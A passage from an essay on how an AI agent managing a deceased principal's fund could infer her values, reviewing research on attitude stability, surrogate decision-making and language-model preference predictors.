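In the *active updating* model, she starts from her last answer and adjusts it for whatever has happened since. The adjustment lasts, because next time she starts from the new answer. In the *settled dispositions* model, she has a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way. The news or her mood may push her away from it on the day of the survey, but she returns to it afterwards. If yₜ is her answer at survey t, U is her fixed tendency and vₜ stands for the influences of the moment, the models are:

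Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Two surveys can't separate these models, because people may give different answers under both. With a third survey, a difference appears. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people return to a baseline, the first two answers should be equally good guides to the third. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fit one equation that covers both cases:

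expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. The important number is φ, the share of the prediction that comes from the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means that people's tendencies are settled, and a φ nearer to 1 means that at least some people are changing permanently.

One example is a survey question about whether a woman who is pregnant after a rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first survey and the second. If all of those changes were mistakes or passing moods, about half of the 257 (129) should have repeated the new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. The 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

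Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Three groups of adults answered these items between 2006 and 2014, each group three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40% of the items. By the same rough count as in the abortion example, fewer than 1% of people changed permanently in two years on most items, and the share didn't exceed 5% on any item.

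The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, where answers changed lastingly at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Changes in behaviour, such as going to church or switching political party, lasted more often than changes in private opinion, perhaps because other people help sustain them. The grandson's forecast would therefore be more believable if Marta had joined a conservation society before she died than if she had once said something kind about herons.

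Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different statistical method to the same 183 items. They analysed each item separately for each group of people, which made 536 data sets, though they describe these as more than 500 questions. The settled model did better in 71% of the data sets and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Since the surveys were the same, this is more a check on the method than new evidence.

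Neither analysis shows that adults rarely change. Random errors in people's answers look just like passing moods, so they can hide some lasting change. The constant α in the 2020 equation would also absorb any shift that moved everybody in the same direction. Vaisey and Kiley warn that neither method can measure what share of people are changing, so the 1% figure is only a rough guide. Each group was also followed for only four years.

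Marta's age doesn't settle the matter either. On most of the survey items where age clearly made a difference, people under 30 changed more than older people. But on eight items older people changed more, including one on whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form clear views about something until they have to. Marta had never had to choose between farming and her village, so at 70 she may have been less settled on that choice than on almost any survey question.

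### Following people for longer

Lersch suspected that the apparent stability was partly due to the surveys being short, because longer studies had reported changes in attitudes after major life transitions. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch analysed 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panels in five countries. People kept changing in lasting ways throughout life, and the changes depended partly on what had happened to them before. But the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

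These results conflict less than they seem to. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a later preprint, attributes the dispute to researchers asking *whether* people change when they should have asked *how much*. A person's values can change a little every decade while her rank among her neighbours stays much the same. If Marta cared more about farming at 70 than nearly everyone else in the village, the safest guess is that she would still have cared more than most at 100, even if she cared somewhat less than before.

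That is a guess about the typical person, but Marta might have had unusual experiences, such as losing her house to a flood or falling in love with an ornithologist. Lersch's finding that change depends on earlier experience makes the grandson's task harder, because he would have to predict thirty years of events and then their effect on her.

### What people expect of their own future

Suppose Marta had written, "I know my own mind, and I will always feel this way about the land." *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gives her agent a reason to be cautious about treating this as good evidence that she wouldn't have changed.

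Quoidbach and colleagues surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the part about values, 2,717 adults rated how important ten values, such as success and security, were to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. People expected their values to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered theirs changing over the same decade of life. The gap was smaller at higher ages but still present among people over 50.

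They also found that people will pay for this mistake. Participants offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others offered only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago within the coming week. Marta's fund looks a little like the more expensive ticket, since it commits money for decades to what she loved at 70. Unlike the concertgoer, though, Marta won't be alive to develop new tastes and find the farms dull.

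Critics have disputed whether the illusion exists. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the comparison relies on people's memories of their former selves, which may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection for personality by comparing their results with a separate study that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where a higher number means less change, the measured figure was 0.52, the remembered one 0.51 and the predicted one 0.65. People therefore remembered the amount of change about correctly but predicted too little. The researchers had no such check for values, which matter more for Marta.

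Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that someone can expect to change and still be unable to name a particular change. Suppose a man has a 20% chance of changing each of five preferences over the next decade. His best prediction for each one is "the same", so he predicts no changes, yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This objection applies well to the questions about favourite foods and best friends, but less well to another part of the research, in which 1,163 people said how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". There too, people expected less change than older people reported.

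Later critics compared averages of life satisfaction over time. In a reply, Quoidbach (2020) points out that if one person's score rises and another's falls by the same amount, the average stays the same although both people have changed. An agent needs to remember this when it sees a flat average. For example, villagers' average attachment to farming may not have changed in thirty years, even though half of them grew fonder of it and half grew tired of it.

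So Marta's confidence that she would never change is weak evidence about whether she would have changed, but much better evidence about whether she wanted to, which matters for whether the change should count.

### Whether the neighbours changed or were replaced

The grandson may point out that nearly everyone in the district now supports wetlands, and say that Marta would have come to support them too. The strength of his argument depends largely on how opinion changed. Opinion can change because people change their minds, or because old people die and younger people with different views take their places. Kiley and Vaisey think the second process, which sociologists call cohort replacement, accounts for much of the change in American attitudes.

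Suppose that 20% of adults in the district preferred wetlands to poor farmland when Marta died, and that 70% do now. If the agent treated today's opinion as a guide to hers, it would put the chance that she would now prefer wetlands at 70%. But if the whole increase came from younger people, today's consensus reflects her successors' views and is almost no evidence of hers. Among people who were adults in her day, the share is still about 20%, and that figure is the better starting point.

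The agent can't assume that every change in opinion happened this way. American views on gay marriage and on legalizing marijuana both shifted a great deal in recent decades. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, while the shift on marijuana came mainly from new generations. The agent can't tell from a poll taken today which kind of change occurred. It would do better to find people who were already adults when Marta died, and ask what they thought then and what they think now. They may misremember their old opinions, though, and those who left the village aren't there to ask.

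English judges have relied on present-day opinion when they had no other evidence of what someone would have wanted. In a case that Lewison discusses, Mr Justice Hoffmann had to make provision for a patient who had never had mental capacity, so there was no record of her preferences. He assumed that she would have been a decent, ordinary person who followed the moral standards of the day. This may be a reasonable way to be fair to her relatives, but it hardly shows what she herself would have wanted. There is likewise no record of what Marta would have valued in the thirty years she didn't live. If the agent fills that gap with contemporary standards, it will conclude that she would have shared the prevailing views only because it assumed so.

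### Inferring new preferences from events

An AI system running Marta's fund might try to work forward from events by asking how a widow in a shrinking village would respond to a flood, a new road or the death of her last farming friend. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on a much easier version of this task. They began by measuring how events affect real people.

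Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys. In each one they described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that standard, 17.5% of 470 events changed someone's preferences.

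The figure rises to about 70% if a move of one point is enough, and falls below 7% if four points are required. Two ratings a fortnight apart can't separate a lasting change from a passing one, which is why Kiley and Vaisey needed three surveys. Li and colleagues left out events that people delayed or cancelled, so we can't tell from the figure how many ratings would have moved anyway. Nearly all the participants were under 40, most worked in data annotation or AI training, and many of the preferences in the study concerned things like food and crowds. Thirteen weeks is also less than a hundredth of thirty years.

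Li and colleagues tested the models on 360 simulated users, generating six months of conversations for each. A typical user at first likes to discuss problems through open-ended questions, but wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. When she later asks for help, the model has to pick the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

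The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models did worse than random guessing, partly because Li and colleagues had removed questions that other models could answer without reading the conversations. When a preference had changed and a model chose wrongly, it picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models did so more than 25% of the time, but most only slightly more.

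Most of those models are now old. Two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on a sample of 200 questions. When Li and colleagues cut the history down to the relevant conversations, the scores were no better, at 27.0% and 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the second pair of scores by 22 and 11 points. A living user can add that sentence when the assistant gets her wrong, but Marta can't, and she has no change to state.

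The test is also easier than Marta's case because it has a correct answer for every invented user. Given the old preference and the event, a majority of three human judges picked the intended new preference on 87% of the items they checked. Real events seldom point so clearly to one new preference, since after a flood one farmer might sell the farm and another might decide never to leave.

A good score could even be misleading. An assistant fails a living user when it serves a preference she no longer holds, but a dead person's "outdated" preference is the last one they had. A model trained to revise its picture of people whenever their circumstances change may become too ready to revise its picture of the dead.

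### Thirty years at an assumed rate

Nobody has measured how often a woman like Marta changes what she cares about, but the agent can still see how much depends on the rate. Suppose that each year she has the same chance, p, of making a lasting change in the value that matters to the decision. The chance that she makes no such change in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of a lasting change | No change after 10 years | No change after 30 years |
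|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |

These rates are assumptions. Kiley and Vaisey's rough figure of less than 1% in *two* years would leave at least an 86% chance of no change after thirty, but only if attachment to a village changes as rarely as answers to a survey question about civil liberties, and if a rate measured over four years holds for thirty. Differences in the rate too small to detect in one person's life determine whether the agent should expect Marta to have stayed the same.

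The sum also uses the same rate for everyone. If half of all people never change and the other half have a 4% chance of changing each year, the average is still 2%, but the share who remain unchanged after thirty years is 65% instead of 55%. Evidence that Marta was one of the people who never change would therefore help more than a better estimate of the average. But her decision may depend on several values. If it depends on three that change independently, each at 1% a year, the chance that all three last those thirty years is only about 40%.

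These figures don't measure which way Marta would have changed. At 5% a year, there is a 79% chance that she would have changed at least once, but the chance that the grandson is right is lower, because she might have become more devoted to farming, lost interest in the village, or changed and then changed back. If only a quarter of the possible changes led to the wetland, his claim would have a probability of about 20%. That quarter is invented too, and research on lifetime change can't provide a real number for one woman.

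### Keep the values she had when she died

Even if the agent could reliably forecast how the dead person's values would have changed, it would still have to decide whether to act on that forecast. One position is that it should correct her beliefs but leave her values as they were.

A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes it attractive to leave out later value change. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He considers his ideals essential to who he is, and tells her that if he loses them, she should regard the man asking for her consent as a corrupted later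 self.

Years later, the middle-aged husband asks for her consent. Parfit thinks the wife may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. Refusing him is hard because he is her living husband, the land is his, and he may think his younger self was naive. Marta's agent doesn't have to refuse anyone like him, since Marta never lived to be 100. So if the wife has some reason to keep her promise despite a living man's protests, the agent has more reason to follow the values Marta held rather than a forecast of how they would have changed.

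The Russian also asked for this treatment, and Marta didn't. For principals who left no such request, the case for freezing their values is that they never had any others. Marta cared about farming and the village when she gave the agent her money, and on Pitcher's view of posthumous harm, only desires she really held can be frustrated. The rule is also easy for living people to understand when they decide whether to leave money, and it makes it much harder for a relative with a wetland business to argue that her values would have changed in the relative's favor.

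Its weakness is that the date of death depends on chance. If the Russian had died at 25, an agent would have to serve his socialism forever, and if he had died at 50, it might have to serve his greed. But wills already work this way. The last valid will takes effect, whatever its maker might have written ten years later, and few people think this wrongs the person she might have become.

The agent also has to decide whether to use the date of signing or the date of death. Marta signed her deed and died at the same age, but a principal who signs at 50 and dies at 70 may have changed in between. People saw those changes, so the agent doesn't need to forecast them. But that principal also had twenty years to amend the deed. If she knew she could and left it alone, the agent should be slow to decide that her new interests had replaced the old instruction.

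### Count the changes she would have welcomed

Freezing a person's values seems too strict if they were trying to change them. Suppose Marta had written at 70 that she was ashamed of knowing so little about the marshes and hoped to learn to love them as her sister did. An agent that held her to her indifference would preserve an attitude she wanted to lose. On an intermediate position, a change counts if the person foresaw it, hoped for it or would have endorsed it.

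The best argument for this is that she sets the standard for judging the change. This resembles Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were", and it explains why the same change can count for one person and not for another. Two neighbours might both have come to prefer wetlands by age 100. If one had hoped for that change and the other had dreaded it, an agent could treat them differently without having its own opinion about wetlands.

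The three conditions are not equally good, though. Parfit's Russian *foresaw* that his ideals would fade, and did everything he could to stop the change from counting. A person's forecast about herself is useful evidence of what would have happened, but it doesn't by itself amount to permission to count the change. A hope is better evidence, especially if she acted on it, for instance by spending her Sundays in the marshes with her sister.

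Whether Marta "would have endorsed" a change is again a hypothetical question, and the answer depends on whether we imagine asking her at 70 or at 100. At 100 she would probably endorse the values she then had, because most people endorse their current values. The altruist in Carlsmith's example who becomes an egoist after reading the novel is also pleased with the result. If Marta's later approval were enough, almost every change would qualify, including one that a manipulative relative had caused. The agent should instead ask what Marta at 70 would have thought of the change and of how it happened.

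Relying on the hopes for change that people write down has a drawback. In their research on self-prediction, Quoidbach and colleagues suspect that people resist the idea of changing because they think their present values are admirable. If so, people will rarely write down a hope that they will come to value something else, and an agent that relies on such hopes will exclude many changes they would have been glad of. This drawback is acceptable because the agent would still serve values the principal really had, whereas wrongly including changes would lead it to serve values that nobody had.

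### Count the life she would have led

The grandson's case depends on the most generous position, which counts Marta's unlived years in full. The best argument for it starts from the fact that people learn from living, so we usually trust their later judgment over their earlier judgment. If Marta had lived to 100 and told the agent to make a wetland, it would have been absurd for the agent to reply that she had preferred farms at 70. It seems unfair that dying at 70 should leave a person stuck with mistakes she could have outgrown by 100.

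Some of those mistakes are serious. Kiley and Vaisey mention that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. If one of them had left a fund for married couples that excluded interracial ones, many people would find it kinder, and perhaps more accurate, to suppose that he would have changed his mind by now than to hold him to the exclusion.

But the agent can openly overrule the exclusion, as it could any other cruel wish, without claiming that the donor would have repented. That claim is especially doubtful here, because opinion on the issue shifted as older people died and younger ones replaced them, so he may well have kept his view to the end.

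The comparison with the living Marta is also weaker than it looks. The agent would obey her at 100 because the decision would still be hers, whether or not she had grown wiser. An imagined decision doesn't have the authority of a real one, as Broström and Johansson argue about hypothetical consent. If her unlived years count in full, the bad ones must count too, including any that would have left her bitter or under a relative's control. People who leave those years out are describing an improved Marta, and need to explain whose idea of improvement they used.

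Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a less drastic way to include later values. Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values will change should choose using a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose Marta at 70 would score the new farmland 8 and the wetland 4, while Marta at 100 would score them 3 and 9. If the later scores get weight w and the earlier ones 1 − w, the farmland scores 8 − 5w and the wetland 4 + 5w, so the wetland wins once w passes 0.4. Because Marta is dead, her agent would have to choose the weight for her, and that choice would determine which option wins.

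Pettigrew's later selves also have a claim because they will exist and have to live with the decision. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) comes closer to Marta's difficulty. He considers someone who would want to be single if she married and would want to be married if she stayed single. He concludes that whether you should choose a life doesn't depend on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. Marta's actual life ended at 70 and left a fund. The woman of 100 judges that life from one Marta never led. Bykvist was writing about people with choices still to make, but if his conclusion extends to the dead, it weakens the grandson's case.

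### Feelings that fade

English courts making a patient's will could once make a small allowance for the years since the patient last had capacity. Megarry's rules, as Lewison sets them out, permitted this because strong feelings sometimes "mellow into indifference, and even family feuds evaporate".

This forecast is modest because it assumes only that an old passion fades, as most people have seen happen in their own families. Suppose Marta had told her agent never to rent to the Kovács family because of a quarrel over a well. Thirty years later, everyone who took part in the quarrel is dead and a Kovács granddaughter wants to rent a field. The agent might reasonably conclude that the ban no longer serves a purpose. The agent may not even need to assume that Marta would have mellowed, since a briefing for Marta at 70 would include the news that her enemies were dead.

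There are two reasons not to extend the allowance further. First, Megarry's patients had lived through the years in question, so their feelings might have faded, whereas Marta's feelings stopped when she died. Second, affection can fade as well as hatred. If thirty years are enough to end her anger at a neighbour, they may be enough to end her love of the village, which would leave the agent with no purpose to serve. A court that disregards old grudges while respecting old affections has a humane policy, but it is choosing which of the patient's feelings to keep.

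For Marta, the agent should start with the values she had at 70 and add a later change only if something she said or did shows that she wanted it. Her letter about the marshes would be enough for the agent to consider the wetland as well as the farmland, but not to choose between them. Neither her grandson's confidence nor the district's opinion would justify adding a change. Even if she had told the agent to do "whatever I would want by then", it would need evidence of how her values were changing. If it found none, it should tell the court that nobody can determine what she would have wanted by then.

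## Estimate the answer from the evidence

Marta can't answer the finished question, so her agent has to use what she left behind and what other people know to estimate what she would choose after her day with a good adviser.

The estimate should be a probability. "She would have moved the fund" could mean that the agent is almost certain or that its estimate is slightly better than a guess, and a court asked to approve the sale will want to know which.

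### What each source is good for

Marta's own writings are usually the best place to start, because they are in her words and often dated. But what people write depends on who will read it. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, who belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. Her posts and messages often repeat this teaching. More recently, she has told a close friend in a few messages that she doubts it, but she still tells her family the old view because she fears their judgment. Counting Alice's statements would favour the church's view, but the messages to her friend may be better evidence of what she thinks.

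Marta may have told the cooperative's annual meeting that the village would always farm, but written to her sister that the lower fields were finished. She had less reason to keep up appearances with her sister.

Writing that addresses the actual decision strongly influences people who decide for others. *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a survey about an imaginary 85-year-old who could no longer decide. When the patient had stated a preference for comfort care in a written directive, 11% of respondents thought the patient's spouse should choose life-extending care. When the stated preference was for life-extending care, 68% did, but about a third still would not have followed it. Marta left no document about salted fields, so her agent has to work with writings that address the decision less directly.

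Past choices can show what someone was willing to give up. If Marta once sold a good field in another district to keep a wet one beside the churchyard, her choice suggests that she cared more about the place than about the quality of the land. But she may also have needed cash that year, or the buyer may have been a cousin. The agent learns more from several choices that point the same way under different circumstances, because a need for cash or a family tie is unlikely to explain all of them.

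People who knew Marta can supply what nobody wrote down, such as what she joked about and what made her angry. But they may misremember after thirty years, or attribute their own wishes to her. The agent should ask them for incidents it can use as evidence, such as her crying when the Novaks gave up their farm, before it asks what she would have wanted. A witness who says "She'd have wanted the wetland" is making an inference, perhaps from incidents the agent would interpret differently.

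Data on similar people provide a *base rate*, the share of them who would choose a given option. The base rate includes nothing specific to the person who died, but it can prevent overconfidence when a single moving letter makes an unusual choice look certain.

A living principal can provide more evidence by answering practice cases. In the study by Sim and colleagues, nine of the fifteen participants changed at least one of their preferences while working through five illnesses. After the fourth illness, one participant lowered both the pain and the expense they would accept from 5 to 1. People may change their general statements about what they value once they consider a concrete case. Marta's sentence about farmland is also a general statement, and she never tested it on a case like this one.

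### How well people predict each other

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) searched the medical literature and found 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. In these studies, a patient who can still decide reads about a hypothetical illness and states which treatment they would want. The surrogate reads the same description and predicts the patient's answer. The 16 studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

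Surrogates correctly predicted which treatment the patient wanted 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

Surrogates do better than a coin flip on yes-or-no questions, so they know something, but they may do no better than someone who knows only the base rate. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always predicts refusal will be right 70% of the time.

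Some of these studies may also have miscounted. Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, criticise a significant number of them for treating an "uncertain" answer as a prediction that the patient would want treatment. Researchers justified this by pointing out that doctors treat patients unless someone refuses. Suppose that 60 of 100 surrogates predict correctly, 20 predict wrongly and 20 don't know. If 15 of the 20 uncertain surrogates are answering for patients who want treatment, the study counts those 15 as correct, and accuracy rises from 60% to 75% although they made no prediction. If most of the 20 patients refuse treatment, the same rule counts most of the uncertain answers as errors.

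The agent could make this mistake too, because Marta's fund also has a default. If a neighbour can't say whether Marta would have moved the farms, that isn't testimony that she would have kept them in the village.

In *Surrogates have not been shown to make inaccurate substituted judgments*, Broström and Johansson (2009) deny that the research supports the usual conclusion. One reason to agree is that a study can only compare the surrogate's prediction with what the patient says that day. A substituted judgment is about what the patient would decide in the real situation, and someone who imagines dementia for five minutes may be wrong about that. So a surrogate could contradict the patient's questionnaire answers and be right, or match them and share her mistake. The 68% is useful to know, but it measures agreement with a stated preference rather than with what the patient would decide in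 the real situation.

Substituted judgment, or deciding as the person would have, can be the right standard even if surrogates often predict the person's wishes wrongly. *Empirical fallacies in the debate on substituted judgment* considers three objections based on empirical research and finds that none of them gives a reason to abandon the standard.

The agent can't assume that a villager's opinion about Marta would be right 68% of the time. The surrogates in these studies predicted the answers of living people, usually their relatives, whereas Marta's neighbours would be remembering a woman who died thirty years ago. The neighbours also have at least four options to consider. But some of them watched her run the cooperative, and that may help them predict her views on farmland more than being married to someone helps a spouse predict their views on resuscitation.

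### Predicting from other people's answers

A *preference predictor* is a statistical or AI system that estimates what a particular person would choose. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a hospital version that would need no personal history. Researchers would survey many people about treatments they might want and measure how the answers vary with characteristics such as age and sex. The system would then predict an unconscious patient's choice from the patient's own characteristics.

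Starke and colleagues have since built a predictor using data from 1,811 Swiss participants. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predictor's average accuracy reached 70.6%, which its developers consider at least as good as that of typical human surrogates. The difference from 68% is too small to mean much, since the two figures come from different people answering different questions.

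Many critics dislike this kind of prediction because it leaves out the patient's own reasons. Two women with the same characteristics get the same prediction, even if one has spent her life arguing against the predicted choice. This objection is much weaker when the prediction is only a starting point that personal evidence can overturn, which is how Marta's agent should use it.

The agent is unlikely to find an existing survey about salted farmland, so it may have to run a small one. It could ask the finished question to people who were adults in the district when Marta died, or find out what the founders of other rural funds did when their land failed. These groups may give different base rates. Former farmers might favour moving more often than people who founded village charities, and Marta belonged to both groups. If the rates differ, the agent should carry the whole range forward instead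 of choosing the figure it likes.

### Predicting from one person's record

In 2024, Earp and others proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a system that would estimate how an individual patient would choose. Its developers would fine-tune a large language model, meaning train it further, on that person's emails, posts, medical records and similar material. The proposal did not include a working system, and Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype in 2026.

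Tests of related systems have had mixed results. In a study from August 2026, a system trained on dilemmas predicted people's choices correctly 81.7% of the time, while surrogates without its help were right 55.0% of the time. But the study included only 12 pairs of people and surrogates, so one pair could shift an average across pairs by up to about eight percentage points. A few unusually predictable people or unusually inaccurate surrogates could explain much of the gap.

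Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had less success with example choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, they asked language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the main experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol use and number of dependent relatives. Giving the models examples of one person's choices did not help them predict that person's other choices. Simple statistical models fitted to a person's choices reached about 82% accuracy.

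The result suggests that the personal choices contained usable information that the language models didn't use. A small fitted model has an easier task, since it only has to estimate how much weight someone gives to each feature of the patients. But 82% may not be better than always predicting the majority's choice. In the main experiment, that would have been right nearly 83% of the time, because 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority.

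Dickerson and colleagues tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models hardly ever varied their answers and rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to toss a coin. An agent that gets a firm answer from such a model should not conclude that Marta would have been equally firm.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test using the LISS panel, a Dutch survey that questions the same people year after year. They gave language models information collected about each person before 2023 and had the models predict that person's later answers. For the panel's regular questions, on subjects such as health, religion and politics, they compared the predictions with the real answers of 500 people.

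| What the model knew about the person | Exact matches with GPT 5.4 | Exact matches with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% | not tested |
| 34 background facts, such as age and income | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 53.6% |

The personal information raised the score by less than six points. With GPT 5.4, more than half of the gain came from background facts such as age and income, and years of the person's own answers added only another 2.4 points. The researchers had also favoured people with many answers on record, who should be easier to predict than someone who left a few letters.

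An exact match is a strict test, because a model that predicts "agree" scores nothing if the person chose "strongly agree". People also don't always repeat their own answers, so an experiment by Park and colleagues, which both defenders and critics of the P4 cite, measured AI agents against people's own consistency. Agents with access to long interviews matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would match only 68%.

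The personas in the Dutch study were better at reproducing how answers were distributed across the whole group. They did worst on subjective questions and on people with unusual patterns of answers. This is a problem for Marta's agent because few people leave their money to buy farmland for a village, so she was probably unusual in the respect that matters most.

### Average scores and unusual people

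*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system can score well on average while learning little about any individual. The researchers gave language models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They compared the results with each person's real personality scores and with the models' results without the posts.

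Giving the models the posts did not consistently improve their predictions, and neither did giving them more posts. The models did better with people near the middle of each scale. For people at the extremes, their predictions often stayed close to the middle, or were good at one end and bad at the other.

A system can have a low average error without being able to tell people apart. Suppose ten people rate their attachment to their village from 1 to 5. Six choose 3, two choose 2 and two choose 4. A system that predicts 3 for everyone is wrong by only 0.4 points on average. If Marta would have chosen 5, the system would still predict 3 and describe her as moderately attached to her village.

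Di Cursi and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but newer ones have a similar problem. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built "twins" of real people from their earlier survey answers. Different models' average accuracy across 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but on individual questions, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was mostly below 0.30. A correlation of 0.30 explains only about 9% of the variation between people. In about half of the tasks, the correlation was no better than random answers might produce.

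The relevance of the information mattered much more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma asked the twins about personality, the features most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the full set of data, while basic demographic facts did much worse. A few letters about why people leave farming may help Marta's agent more than forty years of grocery receipts would.

The twins also avoided mistakes that real people make. In one vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, because harm from acting seems worse to them than greater harm from doing nothing. The twins in five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. In another task, people guess the number of African countries after seeing a misleading figure meant to sway them. The twins in one model gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

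A twin of Marta might likewise use knowledge of hydrology that was not in her briefing, or reason calmly about a risk that would have frightened her. Its answer would then be that of a better-informed or calmer Marta whom nobody had specified, and the agent might not notice.

### Whether to simulate her or search her papers

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful, depending on what the person left behind. If Alice wrote to a friend a month before her accident that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine, the agent can read the message. Fine-tuning a model on it loses the date, who received it and whether Alice was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model uses patterns it learned from other people and may express them in her style, which her family could mistake for evidence about her.

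When the record is mixed, as with Alice and her church, the model tends to reproduce whichever view appears most often. Earp and colleagues suggested training the model longer on the more important material. Marchegiani replies that someone who already knows which material is important can just read it.

The alternative in Marchegiani's paper is a search tool called the Patient Preference Retriever. When a doctor asks a question, the tool searches the patient's messages and records for relevant statements. It quotes them word for word, with dates, sources and links, and sorts them by whether they support or oppose the treatment. It might place an email about not wanting to live attached to machines on one side, and a message about not wanting to leave her children alone on the other. The family and doctors then weigh the statements.

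The tool can compromise privacy. A search for Alice's medical wishes might reveal an affair, or something a friend told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reviewer bound by confidentiality could check the results first. Marta's agent should consider this too, because her death doesn't make it acceptable to reveal her correspondents' secrets, and some of those correspondents may still live in the village.

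Earp and colleagues think fine-tuning can be adjusted to give more weight to the person's own material, and that only experiments will show how well this works. They also point out that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions. In their example, it cites an email that John wrote to Jack in 1990, saying he would never want to live as Jack's father did after a stroke. This is a good reply to the complaint that the system is opaque, provided someone finds and checks the email. But Marchegiani's search tool would have given the agent the same email.

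Marchegiani's choice between a relevant record and an irrelevant one leaves out a common case. Marta may never have said anything that settles the matter, but may have left a hundred small clues in her account books and letters, each slightly favoring one answer. A search tool can list these clues, but a human reader may struggle to add them up. A predictor could combine such weak evidence well, and the fitted models in the kidney study give modest reason for hope. I would still expect little improvement, because hundreds of earlier answers made predictions only slightly better in the Dutch panel.

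In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a different defense of predictors. They accept, for the sake of argument, a very strong version of the complaint that predictions rely on impersonal information, but argue that predictors could still help doctors judge a patient's best interests more accurately, consistently and quickly. Doctors in intensive care often make such judgments, so the benefit could be large.

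That defence doesn't apply to the dead. Marta's agent could use a predictor to estimate what would be good for the four families, but it can ask them instead.

Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly confirm an estimate of what an unconscious patient would want. The patient can't answer, may die without recovering, and may recover with different views. The best test available to them is to ask competent people about hypothetical illnesses and see which method predicts their answers. Where possible, they would also study people shortly before those people lose the ability to decide, and again if they recover. For the dead, this second check can't continue past the last conversation. Accuracy on living people can justify trying a method without confirming that it was right about Marta.

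Marta's agent should therefore search first and keep the original passages. It can use a predictor to suggest where else to look, or to check what the combined evidence supports. A living principal has a better option. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal for a P4 to draft a person's advance directive, which the person would correct and approve. Marta could have done the same with the instructions for her fund while she could still correct the draft.

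### A probability for Marta

Suppose the agent's small survey finds that 40% of comparable people would move the fund to farmland elsewhere. All the numbers in this example are invented. For every two people who would move it, three would not, so the odds in favour of moving it are 2 to 3.

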